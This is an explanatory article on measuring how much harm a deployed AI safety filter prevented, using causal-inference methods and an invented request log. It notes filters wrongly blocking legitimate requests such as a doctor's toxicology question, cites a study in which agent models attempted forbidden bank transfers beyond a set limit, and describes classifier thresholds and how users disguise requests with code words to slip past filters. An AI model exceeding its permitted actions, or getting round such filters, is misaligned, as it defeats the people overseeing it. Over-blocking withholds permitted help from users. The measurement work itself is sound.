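# Estimating how much harm an AI safety filter prevented in the traffic it screened

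## Deployed safety filters, their logs, and why a simple comparison misleads

A safety filter automatically checks what people ask an AI model or what the model answers. It can let an exchange pass, block it, or send the request to a weaker model. AI companies use filters to keep their models from helping with serious misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Filters use computing time and stop some innocent requests, so a company that runs one has reason to ask how much harm it prevented.

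That is hard to answer from the company's own records. When a filter stops a request, nobody sees what the model would have written. The requests the company applies the filter to are also a poor sample of its traffic, because it chooses them for looking risky. Medicine has the same problem. People who take heart drugs have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to patients with bad hearts. The quantity to estimate is the average difference the filter made to the requests it was applied to, which statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated.

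A *screened* request is one on which the filter was in force. All other requests are *unscreened*. A screened request is *blocked* if the filter stopped it and *passed* otherwise.

### What a filter does with a request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop people from using its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

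The filter has two stages. While the model is still writing, a linear probe scores every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes internally, so it adds very little computation. An exchange that scores above a threshold goes to a separate classifier, a small language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that Anthropic retrained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The classifier reads the response together with the request, which helps against users who get the model to write in code words. For example, a recipe whose reagents are called "food flavorings" can look harmless without the request. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

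Because the probe only escalates exchanges, it can raise many false alarms without bothering anyone. On Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a filter scores live traffic without acting on it.

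Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post on the same work, presents the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all production queries, including dangerous ones, and theirs is the definition to use. Neither text gives the split between dangerous and innocent exchanges, and a flag rate cannot measure harm without it.

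A filter can also send a request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the filter caught. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology, chemistry and building frontier language models now go to Claude Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

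Fallback makes prevented harm harder to estimate because the user still receives a response, and if the weaker model gives harmful help, the filter did not prevent that harm. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation also stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message changes the answers to later messages that might not have triggered the filter.

### Why the filter is in force on some requests only

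Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and Opus 5, but only selected requests face a check that can stop them, and the strictness of that check varies.

In the cascade, the probe runs on all traffic but sends only 5.5% of it on for a final verdict. An analyst measuring what the more compute-intensive second stage achieves would treat that 5.5% as the screened requests, but those requests were selected by a score built to track danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the same arrangement for hacking, with a probe on all traffic and then a language model that helps decide whether to block. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, OpenAI selects by subject. A light topic filter flags requests in high-harm areas such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier runs only on those.

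The rules also vary by product. A biology question, such as one about virology, can trigger a fallback on Fable 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. For hacking, Anthropic expects its filters to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, where such searches more often help attackers.

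Anthropic also lifts some restrictions for customers it has vetted. Its Cyber Verification Program removes some blocks for people who hunt for bugs or test defences professionally. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of partners. These customers make the unscreened traffic unusual because they ask some of the most alarming questions for good reasons.

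Account history may matter too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" as part of the company's continuing effort to block fewer legitimate requests, but doesn't specify the signals or how much they count. An account's age and past violations are obvious candidates, but this is a guess. If a company relaxes the filter for accounts it trusts, the filter stays in force mainly for less trusted accounts.

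### What the log contains and what it lacks

An operator's log can hold quite a lot about each request:

- the time, the account and its trust tier, the product and the model
- the text of the request and of the response, where the company keeps them
- the filter's scores, and whether the filter was in force
- the verdict, the policy area behind it, and the model that finally answered

Even these entries can mix the filter's blocks with the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request on the company's programming interface, the user gets a normal response with "refusal" as its stop reason and a category that names the policy area. An Anthropic billing guide adds that the model's own refusals carry the same stop reason, and that the category identifies the classifier blocks. An analyst who overlooks the category will credit the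 filter with refusals the model made on its own.

People outside the company see less. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes testers who had to search logs to find out whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 had answered, because the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate event and not in the answer. One of Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, originally gave users no notice. After an outcry, reported by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback.

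Sometimes the developer has not kept the text that the filter screened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on models of that class to be kept for 30 days, but it did not require this for general access to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced a scheme for enterprise customers to store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, with zero retention for eligible customers until the scheme is ready. Anthropic therefore has little or no text from that traffic to grade afterwards.

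A raw log doesn't record whether a response was harmful, so a grader, at this scale usually another language model, has to judge the responses. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues ran with hired attackers, a grader checked each response against a list of criteria and counted it as harmful if it met at least half as many as the answer from a model without safeguards. A *harmful response* is a delivered response that a grader judges to give harmful help. *Downstream harm* is the damage that someone later does with that response, and the log rarely contains any evidence of it.

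The log also doesn't record the user's intent. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help growing that pathogen reads much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated bad actors exploit this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Hidden intent* is the part of the user's purpose for the response that no logged variable captures.

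The log also lacks the full response that the model would have given to a blocked request. There is nothing to grade if the filter blocked it before the first word, and only a fragment if the block came partway through.

### Potential outcomes, confounders and the causal diagram

Statisticians deal with the missing response using potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for agricultural experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to non-experimental data in the 1970s. Every request has two potential outcomes, whether or not the company screens it. Y1 is the outcome with the filter on, and Y0 is the outcome with the filter off. Each equals 1 if the user gets a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The company observes Y1 for a screened request and Y0 for an unscreened one, but never both for the same request. The filter prevented harm on a request if Y0 is 1 and Y1 is 0, but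 for a screened request Y0, the *unfiltered outcome*, is missing.

Y0 is 0 for some blocked requests, so the number of blocks overstates the harm prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin. The model can also refuse harmful requests without any filter. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 single harmful requests with the production filters off, 96.34% of the responses gave no harmful help. Those were standard test prompts. The figure for blocked requests could be a good deal lower, because some of the people who set off a filter in real traffic will have already found a way around the model's own refusals.

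Y1 can be 1 as well. Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and users trick them into missing others.

The analyst can't observe the same request's outcome both with and without the filter, so they have to compare groups, using the unscreened requests to estimate what would have happened to the screened ones without the filter. This works if the two groups were alike to begin with. A *confounder* makes them differ by influencing both whether a request is screened and how harmful its outcome is.

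Fable 5's testers ran into a similar problem when measuring capability rather than harm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Part of the gap is presumably because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. But the safeguards diverted science questions in particular, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. We can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks using the two pass rates alone.

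A causal diagram shows which variables influence which. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and leaving the arrow out means that it doesn't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory for drawing conclusions from these diagrams.

The basic diagram for a safety filter has four variables: hidden intent, screening (X, which is 1 for screened requests and 0 for the rest), the delivered response, and harm (Y). One arrow runs from screening to the delivered response, because a filter can withhold a response or replace it with a weaker model's, and another runs from the delivered response to harm. These two arrows represent the filter's effect, since in this diagram screening changes harm only through the delivered response.

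Hidden intent has arrows to both screening and harm. It influences screening because people who want something dangerous tend to write requests that score higher, even when they try to hide their intent. It influences harm because they ask for worse things and push harder to get them. The arrow to harm covers every route from intent to harm that bypasses screening. If a diagram doesn't show a hidden cause as a separate variable, the convention is to draw a two-headed arrow between the variables it influences, here screening and harm. Account trust also influences both, but the log contains it, so an analyst can at least compare accounts of the same tier.

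In this diagram, screening is associated with harm in two opposing ways. The filter reduces harm among the requests it screens, but requests with the worst intent are the most likely to be screened, which raises the harm rate in that group. A plain comparison of harm rates combines both effects, so screened requests can show either more or less harm than unscreened ones.

### An invented log

Suppose a company has a log of 1,000,000 requests, and a grader that makes no mistakes has judged every delivered response. The filter ends the exchange when it blocks a request, with no fallback, and doesn't change the responses to requests it passes. All the figures are invented.

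| Invented running example | Screened | Unscreened | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| – from low-trust accounts | 80,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| – from high-trust accounts | 20,000 | 800,000 | 820,000 |
| Blocked requests | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Harmful responses | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Harm rate | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| – unscreened low-trust requests | | 0.5% | |
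| – unscreened high-trust requests | | 0.05% | |

Some of these figures are in the range of real systems. An earlier version of the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage, the same share as the company screens here. The company blocks 0.12% of all requests, which is between the 0.05% of the current cascade and the 0.38% that Anthropic's researchers reported for their first system in 2025. The harm rates have no comparable figures from real systems.

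In a simple comparison of the two groups, screened requests led to harmful responses 0.20% of the time and unscreened requests 0.10% of the time. If the screened requests would have had the unscreened rate without the filter, all 100,000 of them would have produced 100 harmful responses. They produced 200, so the filter appears to have added 100, and an executive who saw only this comparison might switch it off.

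The analyst cannot see what would have happened if the company had left the filter off for the same 100,000 requests. Those requests would have produced 1,000 harmful responses, a rate of 1.0%. With the filter on, they produced 200, so the filter prevented 800, or 80%.

The comparison used 100 as its stand-in for the number of harmful responses to expect without the filter, but the right number was 1,000. That error of 900 is larger than the 800 harmful responses the filter prevented, so a filter that works well appears to have caused 100 extra.

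The log gives some reason to distrust the simple comparison. Low-trust accounts sent 80% of the screened requests but only about 11% of the unscreened ones, and among unscreened requests their harm rate was ten times that of high-trust accounts. But trust can't explain the whole difference between screened and unscreened requests. Without the filter, the screened requests would have had a harm rate of 1.0%, twice the rate of even the low-trust unscreened requests. In this example, the rest of the difference comes from hidden intent, which affected which requests were screened but isn't recorded in the log.

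Counting blocks, by contrast, overestimates the number of harmful responses prevented, giving 1,200 instead of 800. Since passed requests get the same response they would have got without the filter, all 800 prevented responses are among the blocked requests, and the other 400 blocks prevented no harm. Some of those 400 requests came from people with an innocent purpose, and the model itself would have refused others. The log records all 1,200 blocks the same way, so it doesn't show which ones prevented a harmful response.

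## The quantity to estimate: the filter's effect on the requests it screened

The filter in the invented log prevented 800 harmful responses among 100,000 screened requests. As a change in the harm rate, that is −0.80 percentage points, with a minus sign because the filter lowered the rate. This average is the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT), and its definition is

ETT = E[Y1 − Y0 | X = 1] = E[Y1 | X = 1] − E[Y0 | X = 1]

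E stands for an average, and the condition after the bar restricts it to screened requests. The first term on the right is the harm rate of those requests with the filter on, which is 0.20% in the log. The second is the rate the same requests would have had with the filter off. This rate is 1.0% in the example, but a real company wouldn't know it, and estimating it is most of the work of estimating the ETT.

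### Where the idea comes from and which decision it informs

Economists needed this quantity to evaluate job-training programmes, because the people who enrol in them differ from those who don't. Heckman (1999), in *Accounting for Heterogeneity, Diversity and General Equilibrium in Evaluating Social Programs*, separates a programme's effect on its participants from its effect on a randomly selected person, and traces the distinction to his 1985 work with Robb.

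*Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) opens with two cases. In the first, a patient has accepted a painful dose of serum and wonders what the chances of recovery would have been on a lower dose. The treatment can't be rerun, and results from randomly chosen patients could mislead because doctors gave the serum to people they judged to need it, who may react differently to a lower dose. In the second, a policy maker is considering ending a job-training programme and wants to know how much future income its trainees would lose. The general population's earnings are a poor guide to what the trainees would have earned without training, because people who enrol have special needs and qualities.

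Shpitser and Pearl write the missing quantity as P(Y_x = y | x′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under treatment x, among those who actually got treatment x′. For the filter, this is the chance of a harmful response with the filter off, among requests that had it on, which is 1.0% in the example. They call this probability the ETT, whereas Heckman uses the name for the difference between the two outcomes, as in the formula above. The other term in that difference, the rate of harmful responses with the filter on, can be measured from the log, so an analyst who has either version can calculate the other.

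A company deciding whether to keep its filter where it now runs is in the policy maker's position. Switching the filter off would change what happens to the screened requests, so the company needs the average effect on those requests. In the example, it would weigh the 800 harmful responses the filter prevented against the cost of running the filter and the 400 blocks that prevented nothing. Smith (2000), in *A Critical Survey of Empirical Methods for Evaluating Active Labor Market Policies*, says that such effects are estimated to inform decisions about expanding and ending programmes. The ETT informs the decision to end a programme, but deciding whether to expand one requires a different average.

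Doctors have the same question about new treatments already in use. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines how much proton therapy, a newer kind of radiotherapy, reduces swallowing problems compared with the standard photon therapy. It examines the effect only for patients who now get protons, because those are the patients doctors expected to benefit.

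The ETT compares the existing filter with no filter. It doesn't measure whether a stricter threshold or a better classifier would prevent more harm.

### Effects on other traffic, and catch rates in tests

Suppose extending the filter to the unscreened requests would cut their harm rate from 0.10% to 0.02%. The filter's effect then depends heavily on which requests the analyst averages over.

| Invented running example | Screened | Unscreened | All traffic |
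|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate with the filter off | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| Harm rate with the filter on | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.038% |
| Effect, in percentage points | −0.80 | −0.08 | −0.152 |
| Harmful responses prevented | 800 | 720 | 1,520 |

The average effect on all traffic is the average of the effects on screened and unscreened requests, weighted by each group's share of requests (*Classical causal effects strategies*, 2017). Here that is 0.1 × (−0.80) + 0.9 × (−0.08) = −0.152. An executive who mistook this figure for the effect on screened requests would conclude that the filter had prevented 152 harmful responses instead of 800.

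The effect on the unscreened requests, −0.08 points, is the one to use when deciding whether to screen more traffic. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends it for planning how to expand a programme to people it doesn't yet reach. Expanding the filter to these requests would prevent 720 harmful responses, nearly as many as it prevents now, but the company would have to screen nine times as many requests to prevent them. The filter would prevent fewer than one harmful response per thousand newly screened requests, compared with eight per thousand among those it screens now.

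According to Heckman, a programme's effect on participants equals its average effect on everyone if either the programme affects everyone alike or people don't enter it based on what they gain from it. A safety filter normally meets neither condition, because the company applies it to the requests where it expects to prevent the most harm.

When the size of an effect is related to who gets the treatment, even a perfect estimate of the ETT does not determine the average effect, as *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) points out. In the example, a filter that can only block might remove anywhere from none to all of the 900 harmful responses in the unscreened traffic. With an ETT of −0.80, the average effect on all traffic could therefore be anything from −0.17 to −0.08.

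If the company switches the filter on above a certain risk score, an analyst can also estimate its effect on borderline requests by comparing those just above and just below the cut-off. The most dangerous requests probably score far above the cut-off, so the effect on borderline requests may be much smaller than the ETT.

Companies more often publish results from red-team tests, in which people attack the system on purpose. These tests give a catch rate, the share of harmful test requests that the filter stops. Suppose the filter in the example stops 95% of a red-team set. This differs from the 80% of harmful responses it prevented in traffic because the test set contains different attacks. The catch rate also doesn't reflect how common dangerous requests are. If half as many of the screened requests were dangerous, the filter would still stop 95% of the test set, but the ETT would shrink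 to about −0.40.

The red-team results of Cunningham and colleagues have the same limitation. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older filter and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one that reads the response together with the request. The newer filter's rate per query was about half the older one's, which is useful evidence for choosing between them, although the ratio is rough because attackers found only two vulnerabilities in the newer filter. But the queries all came from people trying to break the system, so the rates can't be converted into a number of harmful responses prevented among ordinary users.

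### An identity that links the ETT to all traffic

The harm rate of all traffic with the filter off, E[Y0], is an average over screened and unscreened requests:

E[Y0] = E[Y0 | X = 1] P(X = 1) + E[Y0 | X = 0] P(X = 0)

P(X = 1) is the share of requests that the company screens. Unscreened requests had the filter off anyway, so their unfiltered outcome is the outcome in the log, and Y can replace Y0 in the last term:

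E[Y0] = E[Y0 | X = 1] P(X = 1) + E[Y | X = 0] P(X = 0)

In the example, the equation is 0.19% = 1.0% × 0.1 + 0.10% × 0.9. The log contains every number on the right except the 1.0%. An analyst who learned the 0.19% from, say, a randomised experiment could solve for the missing number: (0.19% − 0.09%) / 0.1 = 1.0%.

A more direct version comes from writing out the actual harm rate of all traffic, E[Y], in the same way and subtracting the identity from it. The unscreened terms cancel, leaving

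ETT = (E[Y] − E[Y0]) / P(X = 1)

With the example's numbers, (0.11% − 0.19%) / 0.1 = −0.80 percentage points. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, reaches this formula without potential outcomes, which he considers unnecessary for defining the ETT. He imagines a person deciding whether to take aspirin, who resembles the people who took it but not necessarily those who didn't. The formula gives the effect for people like that without measuring what made them different. Similarly, an analyst who knew both harm rates would not need to observe hidden intent to calculate the filter's effect.

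The identity has only one missing harm rate if the treatment has two values. Shpitser and Pearl show that experiments cannot in general recover the ETT, and give the two-valued treatment as a case where they can. Suppose the company runs the filter at a standard setting on 60,000 of the screened requests and at a strict setting on the other 40,000. The identity then has two missing harm rates. Without the filter, both groups might have had a rate of 1.0%, or the strict group might have had 2.0% and the standard group 0.33%. Both cases give a total of about 1,000 harmful responses. The company could still merge the two settings and estimate the effect of switching both off, but it couldn't tell from this equation which setting had prevented more harm.

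### What counts as the treatment

The treatment in the ETT is having the filter in force, whether or not it then blocks the request. Most screened requests pass. If the filter leaves these requests alone, their effect is zero, and the whole ETT comes from the blocked ones:

ETT = (share of screened requests blocked) × (average effect among the blocked)

The filter blocked 1,200 of 100,000 screened requests, or 1.2%. Of those blocked, 800 would have led to a harmful response, so the average effect among blocked requests is −800/1,200, or about −66.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 1.2% block rate gives an average effect of −0.80 percentage points across all screened requests.

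The company therefore only needs to find out what the model would have written in response to the 1,200 requests that the filter blocked. It already has the responses to the other 98,800 of the 100,000 screened requests.

The split also makes it easier to compare figures from companies that define "screened" differently. An operator that runs a lightweight check on all its traffic could count all 1,000,000 requests as screened. Its ETT would then be −0.08 points instead of −0.80, though the filter would have prevented the same 800 harmful responses. An average effect is therefore hard to interpret without the number of requests screened.

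Suppose a weaker model answers the blocked requests, and gives harmful help on 100 of the 800 that the stronger model would have answered harmfully. The filter then prevented 700 harmful responses, and the ETT is −0.70. The formula still holds, and the log contains the weaker model's answers, so a grader can check them.

The weaker model may also be worse at refusing. If it gives harmful help on 20 of the 400 requests that would have come to nothing, the filter has caused 20 harmful responses, and the ETT becomes −0.68. Because the ETT is a net figure, it would be the same if the filter had prevented 680 harmful responses and caused none. An average gain can conceal many individual losses. Using data from an experiment on a large American job-training programme, Heckman found that women gained about $400 on average, but that under one set of assumptions about 43% of them lost by taking part.

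Fallback also complicates what "filter on" means. *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (2023) states the standard assumption that a treatment comes in only one version and that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome. The filter on Anthropic's Fable models doesn't meet the first part. In Anthropic's apps, many blocked requests automatically go to a weaker model, but if the user has turned this off, a block pauses the conversation. API customers get no fallback unless they configure one. The ETT averages over the mix of these arrangements among the screened requests, so it can change when people change their settings, even if the classifier stays the same.

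The second part of the assumption fails when a block moves the rest of the conversation to the weaker model. An analyst can deal with this by treating each conversation as one unit and asking whether it contained any harmful response.

Some filters change responses without blocking them. Willison wrote about one, the hidden safeguard that Fable 5 launched with. A log could list a request altered this way as passed, with a normal-looking response, and the formula would then give an effect of zero, whatever the safeguard's actual effect. The company has to record every request on which the filter altered the response and count those together with the blocked ones.

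*The filter's presence may change how people write.* A user who knows about the filter may disguise a request that they would otherwise have written plainly. Y0 could then mean the outcome of the same disguised text with the filter off, or the outcome if the filter had never existed and the user had written something else. The ETT in the running example uses the first meaning. Heckman warns of a similar difference in programme evaluation, where economists usually assume that people outside a programme fare as they would if it didn't exist.

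The difference between the two meanings could be large. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, one technique for disguising requests cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. If a filter drives attackers to use such techniques, they will get worse answers even when they get past the filter. The ETT leaves out this benefit because it takes the disguised text as given.

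A filter might wrongly block a question from a doctor who asks about a toxin because a patient has swallowed it. In some areas, including toxicology, Anthropic's filters for the Fable models catch a large fraction of the questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The response to the doctor would not have been harmful, so Y0 is 0, and if the filter blocks the question, Y1 is 0 too. The filter's effect on this request is therefore zero, even if the patient suffers from the delay.

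With harmful responses as the outcome, a filter that only blocks can't have an ETT above zero. A company could improve its ETT from −0.80 to −1.00 by blocking all 100,000 screened requests, 99,000 of which would have led to no harmful response. It should therefore report wrong blocks alongside the ETT. Wrong blocks are unlikely to disappear soon. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic is working to reduce false alarms but won't give up its aggressive overall approach.

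### What counts as harm

The running example counts harmful responses because a grader can find them in the log, but the count depends on the threshold for calling a response harmful. Cunningham and colleagues used a grading method from Anthropic's 2025 system, in which the grader considers whether an answer offers concrete steps and whether an incomplete answer still gives significant progress. The threshold is half the number of criteria that an unprotected model's answer meets. A weaker model's answer that meets 60% as many therefore counts the same as the full answer it replaced, and the filter gets no credit even though the user got noticeably less help.

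Changing the threshold can also change how we judge a filter. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an early version of their two-stage filter, attackers in the bounty programme found five ways to get harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. None of the five worked on all eight questions with a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. By the second standard, no attack in the programme succeeded, though expert attackers outside it eventually found attacks that worked universally.

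For AI agents, which act through software tools, counting blocked attempts can overstate how much harm a filter prevented. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. On tasks that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, but completed them in only 41% when the software let them through. Someone counting blocked attempts would therefore credit the block with preventing twice as many violations as occurred without it. The simulation was small and the paper doesn't fully explain the gap, but the result is a reason to measure the outcome with the block off instead of assuming that every attempt would have succeeded.

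Most companies care about harmful responses because of what people might do with them. A filter can do well at preventing harmful responses but badly at preventing the harm people do with them.

Suppose that without the filter, 995 of the 1,000 harmful responses to screened requests would have gone to people who were curious or lacked the skill or will to do damage. The other five would have gone to five people who would have used them to cause serious damage. These five are skilled and careful, so the filter blocks only one of their requests, along with 799 of the others. It prevents 800 of the 1,000 harmful responses (80%) but only one of the five cases of downstream harm (20%). If the one skilled person it blocked then finds the information elsewhere, the filter has prevented no downstream harm.

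The filter could also prevent a larger share of downstream harm than of harmful responses. If it had caught all five dangerous users and 795 of the others, its ETT would still be −0.80, but it would have prevented all the downstream harm from screened requests, provided the five found no other source. The 80% figure applies to downstream harm only if the prevented responses would have been as likely to lead to damage, and to damage as severe, as the ones that got through. There is reason to doubt this, since people with serious plans have the most to gain from learning to evade the filter.

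An analyst can't estimate downstream harm from the log alone. A catastrophic attack is so rare that a company may see none among either its screened or its unscreened requests, and if one did happen, investigators might never trace it to a particular response. The analyst therefore has to combine the ETT with outside evidence on how often a harmful response leads to damage, and for which users.

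## When logs alone give the answer: conditions on the causal diagram

The log doesn't contain the harm rate that the screened requests would have had with the filter off, but sometimes the analyst can calculate it from what the log does contain. Whether this is possible depends on which variables influence which, so the analyst first has to draw a causal diagram and be ready to defend it. The rate is *identified* if the diagram and an unlimited amount of log data leave only one possible value for it. Shpitser and Pearl worked out which diagrams make such a rate identified and how to find the formula for it when they do.

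### Back-door paths and how to block them

A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path from screening to harm may carry the filter's effect if its first arrow points out of screening. A *back-door path* starts with an arrow pointing into screening, so it runs through a cause of screening and carries none of the filter's effect. In the diagram for the invented log, one back-door path runs from screening to harm through account trust, and another runs through hidden intent.

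An analyst can block some of these paths by holding a variable fixed, which means comparing only requests that have the same value of it. Holding the wrong variable fixed can open a path instead. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, gives a rule for each way that three variables can line up:

- *Chain* (A → B → C): holding B fixed blocks the path. If an account's age influences screening only through its trust tier, then age and screening are unrelated among accounts of the same tier.
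- *Fork* (A ← B → C): holding B fixed blocks this path too. Trust influences both screening and harm, and comparing requests within a tier removes the association it creates between them.
- *Collider* (A → B ← C): the path is blocked to begin with, and holding B fixed opens it. So does holding fixed anything that B influences.

Adjusting for one more logged variable can make an estimate worse if that variable is a collider, meaning a common effect of two others. Suppose a company flags accounts for either payment trouble or suspicious behaviour, and payment trouble also gets an account's requests screened. Across all accounts, payment trouble is unrelated to intent, but a flagged account with no payment trouble must have been flagged for suspicious behaviour. Among flagged accounts, the screened requests therefore come from users with better intent on average, and an analyst who looks only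 at those accounts will wrongly attribute the resulting difference in harm to the filter.

### Adjusting for the trust tier

Suppose that a set of logged variables, Z, blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the filter affects. Shpitser and Pearl's back-door corollary then gives the missing rate:

P(Y0 = y | X = 1) = Σ_z P(y | z, X = 0) P(z | X = 1)

The sum runs over the groups that Z defines. The analyst takes the harm rate of the unscreened requests in each group, then averages those rates, weighting each group by its share of the *screened* requests.

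In the invented log, low-trust accounts sent 80% of the screened requests and high-trust accounts sent 20%. The unscreened harm rates were 0.5% and 0.05%. If trust is the only thing to adjust for, the missing rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.05% = 0.41%

The harm rate with the filter on was 0.20%, so the estimated ETT is −0.21 percentage points, or 210 harmful responses prevented.

The textbook adjustment formula estimates the average effect across all traffic, so it weights the groups by their shares of that traffic, here 18% and 82%. An analyst who used those weights would get 0.131%, compare it with 0.20%, and wrongly conclude that the filter had added harm.

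Even with the right weights, the estimate is only about a quarter of the true effect of −0.80, but it has the correct sign, unlike the simple comparison.

### What the adjustment assumes

The estimate of −0.21 is wrong because the formula's first premise, that the analyst has logged and adjusted for everything that influences both screening and harm, does not hold. This premise is easier to meet for filters than in medicine. Some of a doctor's reasons for prescribing a drug are never written down, but a company writes the software that decides which requests to screen (the router) and can log everything the router reads. Hidden intent can influence the router only through those inputs, such as the wording of the request or the account's history, so holding all of them fixed blocks the path through intent, even though nobody has measured it.

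The invented company's router plainly used more than the trust tier. Adding its other inputs to Z would help only up to a point. If the router follows a fixed rule and Z contains all its inputs, requests with the same Z are either all screened or all unscreened, so the screened requests have no matching unscreened ones to compare with.

The second premise is that the filter affects none of the variables in Z. The filter may affect anything that happens after screening, including the length of the conversation, later complaints and account suspensions, so the trust tier has to be the tier at the time of the request. Suppose the company demotes a high-trust account whenever one of its unscreened requests gets a harmful response, and relabels that request as low-trust in the log. All 400 harmful responses to unscreened high-trust requests would move to the low-trust group. The low-trust rate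 would rise to 900/100,400, or about 0.90%, the high-trust rate would fall to zero, and the estimated ETT would go from −0.21 to about −0.52. The new estimate is closer to the truth only by luck, since the relabelling has nothing to do with hidden intent.

The third premise is overlap, which means that every kind of screened request needs unscreened counterparts. If the company had screened every low-trust request, there would be no 0.5% to put in the formula. Unscreened requests don't need screened counterparts when estimating the ETT. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) states the requirement for adjustment as a positive chance of *no* treatment wherever there is a positive chance of treatment. A company that never screens its vetted partners can still estimate the ETT, because it has no screened partner requests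 to find counterparts for. It couldn't use the same method to estimate the filter's average effect on all traffic, which includes the partners.

The ETT also requires a weaker assumption about how the groups compare. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) notes that only the untreated outcome has to be unrelated to treatment after covariate adjustment. For a filter, this means that screened and unscreened requests of the same kind must have the same harm rate with the filter off, but can differ in any way with the filter on. For example, a company might screen mainly the requests that its classifier is good at judging. The filter would then work better on the screened traffic than elsewhere, but this doesn't bias the ETT, because the company observes the filter's results on that traffic directly.

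### Matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation

With two trust tiers, the formula takes one line of arithmetic. When Z includes filter scores, products and features of the text, it has too many combinations of values for a table, so analysts compute the same quantity with other methods.

*Matching* pairs each screened request with an unscreened one that has the same Z. In the invented log, the 80,000 low-trust matches would contain about 400 harmful responses and the 20,000 high-trust matches about 10, again giving a total of about 410 per 100,000.

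*Weighting* keeps all the unscreened requests and gives each a weight equal to the odds of screening for its kind of request. These odds are 80,000/100,000 = 0.8 for low trust and 20,000/800,000 = 0.025 for high trust. The weighted number of harmful responses is 500 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.025 = 410, and the weights add up to 100,000.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts harm. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a rate of 0.3% for unscreened low-trust requests but is right about high-trust ones. Its average prediction for the screened requests is 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 0.05% = 0.25%. It predicted 300 harmful responses from the unscreened low-trust group, but there were 500. Multiplying the shortfall of 200 by the weight of 0.8 gives 160, which adds 0.16 percentage points and brings the estimate back to 0.41%. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the shortfall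 is zero on average, so the estimate is still right. The method can't correct for a missing confounder, but otherwise it fails only if both the model and the weights are wrong.

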